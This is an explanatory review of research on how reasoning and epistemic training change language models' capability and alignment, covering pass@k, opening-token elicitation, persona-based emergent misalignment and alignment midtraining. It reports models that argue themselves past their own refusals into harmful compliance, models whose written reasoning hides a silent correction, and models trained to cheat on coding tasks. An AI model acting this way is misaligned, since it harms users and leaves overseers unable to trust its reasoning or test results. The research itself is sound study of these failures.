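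Ren and colleagues tested whether habits learned from Countdown puzzles transfer to other tasks. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,000 Countdown solutions with long reasoning. Its score rose from 77.8% to 91.5% on MATH-500, from 44.1% to 53.0% on GPQA-Diamond and from 37.5% to 43.8% on LiveCodeBench. The puzzles contain no science or programming, so the model must have gained something more general. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model, improved only from 53.7% to 54.5% on MATH-500. It may have lacked the mathematical knowledge that the habits help a model use.

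These habits can transfer widely and raise capability but still make alignment worse. When Ren and colleagues trained models on mathematics with long reasoning, the models complied with many more harmful requests. Training on the same problems and final solutions, but without the exploratory reasoning, increased compliance much less. They also measured how often the model talked itself into helping, for example by deciding that a request was "for educational purposes". This happened in 6.3% of responses before training, 31.0% after training without long reasoning and 67.3% after training with it. They suggest that the model had learned to persist through obstacles and treated its own refusal as one.

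A model may also check its work without writing the check down. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes into the reasoning of four open models. On GSM8K, the three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right final answer in 55–78% of cases even though their written reasoning still ended in a wrong one. They openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of cases.

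The researchers compared the models' internal representations in these recoveries with those in ordinary correct solutions, and used the average difference as a "critique" direction. Adding this direction made the models better at detecting mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. Checking therefore seems to be partly an ability the models already have and developers can strengthen. But correcting a mistake silently does little for honesty, because a person reading the reasoning would see only the mistake.

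### New ability or easier access to old ability

Epistemic training might mostly make existing abilities easier to reach. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a model solves one problem 40% of the time and another 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easier problem 90% of the time and never solves the harder one.

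| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

An ordinary test would record a large improvement, but the model can now solve only one of the two problems. In practice researchers don't know $p$, so they sample $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With two correct answers in ten attempts, pass@5 is $1 - 56/252$, or about 78%.

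In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. This held in several families of models. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. When the researchers read the base model's rare successes on the hardest GSM8K problems it could solve, they found valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, while learning from a stronger model's solutions could add them.

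Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, argue that the conclusion doesn't extend to models that use tools. They trained a model to search for information, then gave it 100 questions in which each search depends on the result of the last, such as finding the nationality of a film's director. With 64 attempts at each question, the trained model solved five questions that the original couldn't and failed one that the original could solve. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence of new ability. The advantage over supervised training on the same problems is clearer. The reinforcement-trained model solved nine questions that the supervised model couldn't, and failed only one that the supervised model solved. On mathematics, which it wasn't trained on,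 the reinforcement-trained model gained three problems and lost three.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) did raise pass@k substantially with another method, described in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, then applied reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But the teacher's solutions may have supplied the new ability, so the result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' conclusion. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a February 2026 review, calls the question unresolved and suggests that the answer depends on how close the base model is to solving the task.

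In October 2026, Wang, Dravid and colleagues showed in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* that a short fixed opening can be enough to bring out an ability a base model already has. When they made every response from the base model Olmo-3-7B start with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", its MATH-500 score rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with reinforcement learning. Starting with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's score from 72% to 87%. Reinforcement learning made the same openings much more common, raising the probability of Olmo's from 0.14 to 0.65.

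The openings work because of associations in the training data. "Okay" starts 83% of the artificial reasoning examples in one stage of Olmo's training. When the researchers repeated part of that stage with "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout, starting a response with "Chicken" raised the MATH-500 score to 37.2%, compared with 2.4% without the replacement.

If a model given epistemic training starts its replies with "Okay, let me check what the question gives", its mathematics score might rise because of those opening words and not because of the checking. This could easily mislead a study, but researchers can test for it by giving the untrained model the same opening. Opening words might also explain some of the transfer from Countdown, since the example solutions there came from a reasoning model and may have taught Qwen to start in a more useful way.

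The same opening also brought Olmo's refusals closer to those of the finished Olmo assistants, which mostly refuse unsafe requests and answer harmless ones that merely sound unsafe. So two tokens improved both mathematics and a measure of alignment without any training. But the effect is sensitive to punctuation and spacing. When the researchers replaced the full stop and blank line with a space and put a comma after "Okay", the model gave harmful responses to 42.4% of unsafe requests, compared with 0.2% for the original opening.

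Elicitation doesn't explain everything. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and they studied only reinforcement learning applied directly to base models. Elicitation can also be very valuable, even if the model learns nothing new. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time instead of 2% is much more useful to someone who can't recognise the one correct answer among 256.

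### Longer answers

A model that questions a problem usually writes more, and the extra reasoning can raise its score whether or not the questioning helps. Researchers can test for this by cutting off the trained and untrained models' responses at the same number of tokens and comparing their scores at several limits. If the trained model is ahead only when it can write more, length probably explains the gain. Cutting off responses can unfairly lower the score of a model that would have written less if given the limit, so researchers should also let the untrained model use the extra tokens. For example, if the trained model writes 3,000 tokens per problem and the untrained one writes 1,000, the untrained model could answer three times and submit its most common answer.

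Wang and colleagues ran the first kind of test. The "Okay" opening increased the average length of Olmo's responses from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but it improved accuracy at every length limit from 1,000 tokens up. Some other openings produced responses about twice as long as the "Okay" ones and scored worse than no fixed opening. Ren and colleagues likewise found that responses were often longest at the stage of training with the lowest scores.

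Length is less of a worry when a method makes answers shorter. In the self-verification study, practice at judging shortened the largest model's answers.

### A shared persona

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones. One explanation is that a model learns from pretraining text to imitate many kinds of character, or personas. Insecure code is more typical of a malicious or careless writer than of an honest one, so training on it can strengthen a whole malicious persona. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes research in which shifting a persona reduced the training loss faster than learning the narrow behaviour alone.

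There is good causal evidence for this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions that existed in a model before fine-tuning. Removing them from the model's representations during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model with no harmful training produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) returned misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour by adjusting single persona features in four open models.

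Jagadeesh and colleagues propose that beneficial training works in the same way, which would explain why training for good conduct in health conversations reduced cheating in code. Epistemic training could have a similar effect if honesty about evidence is part of a generally trustworthy persona. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which training a model on one set of facts made it more truthful about unrelated facts. Conversely, *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) argues that training a model against its own beliefs can make it misaligned, building on evidence that training on invalid mathematics solutions made models more "evil". These results are suggestive, but they don't show that training in premise checking or calibration shifts a persona.

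Even if it does, the persona explanation predicts broader gains in alignment than in mathematics. A persona affects which abilities a model uses. Suppose a model knows how to solve 80% of a set of problems and uses that knowledge correctly 90% of the time, so it scores 72%. A more careful persona could raise the score to 80% at most, because being careful doesn't teach the model methods it lacks. But whether the model admits that it can't solve the remaining problems may depend almost entirely on its persona.

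*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) gives some support to this distinction. Prompts that told models to act as experts improved alignment but lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and shorter prompts lowered them less. This result comes from prompting rather than training, but it makes it harder to assume that improving a model's persona will also improve its knowledge.

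How far a persona's behaviour spreads also depends on where the model learns it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes training models to cheat while a prompt assigned them a persona such as "Competitor". The cheating stayed mostly within that persona. When the researchers first trained the model to respond to the persona prompt much as it did by default, the cheating spread to other contexts, and a measure of its narrowness fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. If good behaviour follows the same rule, premise checking should spread further when a model learns it in ordinary conversations than in a special format for maths problems.

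### Alignment gains that fade with distance

A persona doesn't always survive later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AI systems choose an aligned action. They trained a second copy on documents in which AI systems choose a misaligned action, and a third copy skipped midtraining. All three then had the same reasoning training, with no safety training.

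The documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions about similar situations, and a smaller effect on questions drawn from a textbook on AI safety. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on aligned documents and the copy trained on misaligned ones mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On tests of agents, including impossible coding tasks, the three copies' averages did not differ significantly.

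OpenAI suggests that reading about AI alignment at all may have mattered more than which action the AI systems in the documents chose. The three copies also had similar scores on GPQA-Diamond and competitive programming, so the documents had no noticeable effect on reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining*, which supplied the documents, had reported a small drop in capability.

Trait training, by contrast, did reduce cheating on impossible coding tasks. The two experiments differ in several ways. Trait training rewarded the model's own behaviour, while midtraining had it read about other systems. Trait training also ran alongside the standard reinforcement learning, so the model had no long later stage in which to lose what it had learned.

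### Keeping the ability without the behaviour

If a capability gain depends on an alignment habit, removing the habit should remove some of the gain. In another set of experiments from May 2026, researchers tested how closely an ability is tied to the behaviour a model shows while learning it. They fine-tuned a model on two tasks at once, with opposite styles. For example, it might learn to hedge when answering questions about recent events and to sound confident when solving a table-lookup puzzle. They then asked it to do each task in the other task's style.

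On these two fairly easy tasks, the model did nearly as well after switching between hedging and confidence, or between bold and plain text. It had more trouble switching from step-by-step reasoning to immediate answers. On questions about recent events, which shouldn't require much reasoning, the gap between step-by-step and immediate answers kept growing during training, apparently because the model had come to rely on the written steps.

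On chess puzzles, by contrast, switching styles substantially reduced performance, even when the only change was between bold and plain text. The researchers suggest that abilities may depend more on the training style when tasks are harder, but chess differed from the other tasks in several ways, including the length of the answers. The models also increasingly failed to switch when asked, which made some of the comparisons unreliable. All the training was supervised, so the results might differ with reinforcement learning.

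The hedging result suggests that a company could drop a model's expressions of doubt and keep the ability it learned alongside them. But the hedges in this experiment were phrases that another model had written around a known answer, so they didn't reflect which questions the trained model could answer. Nobody has yet run the same test on a model trained to state calibrated confidence. Habits such as verifying steps should be harder to drop than hedges, because they are part of how the model reaches its answer.
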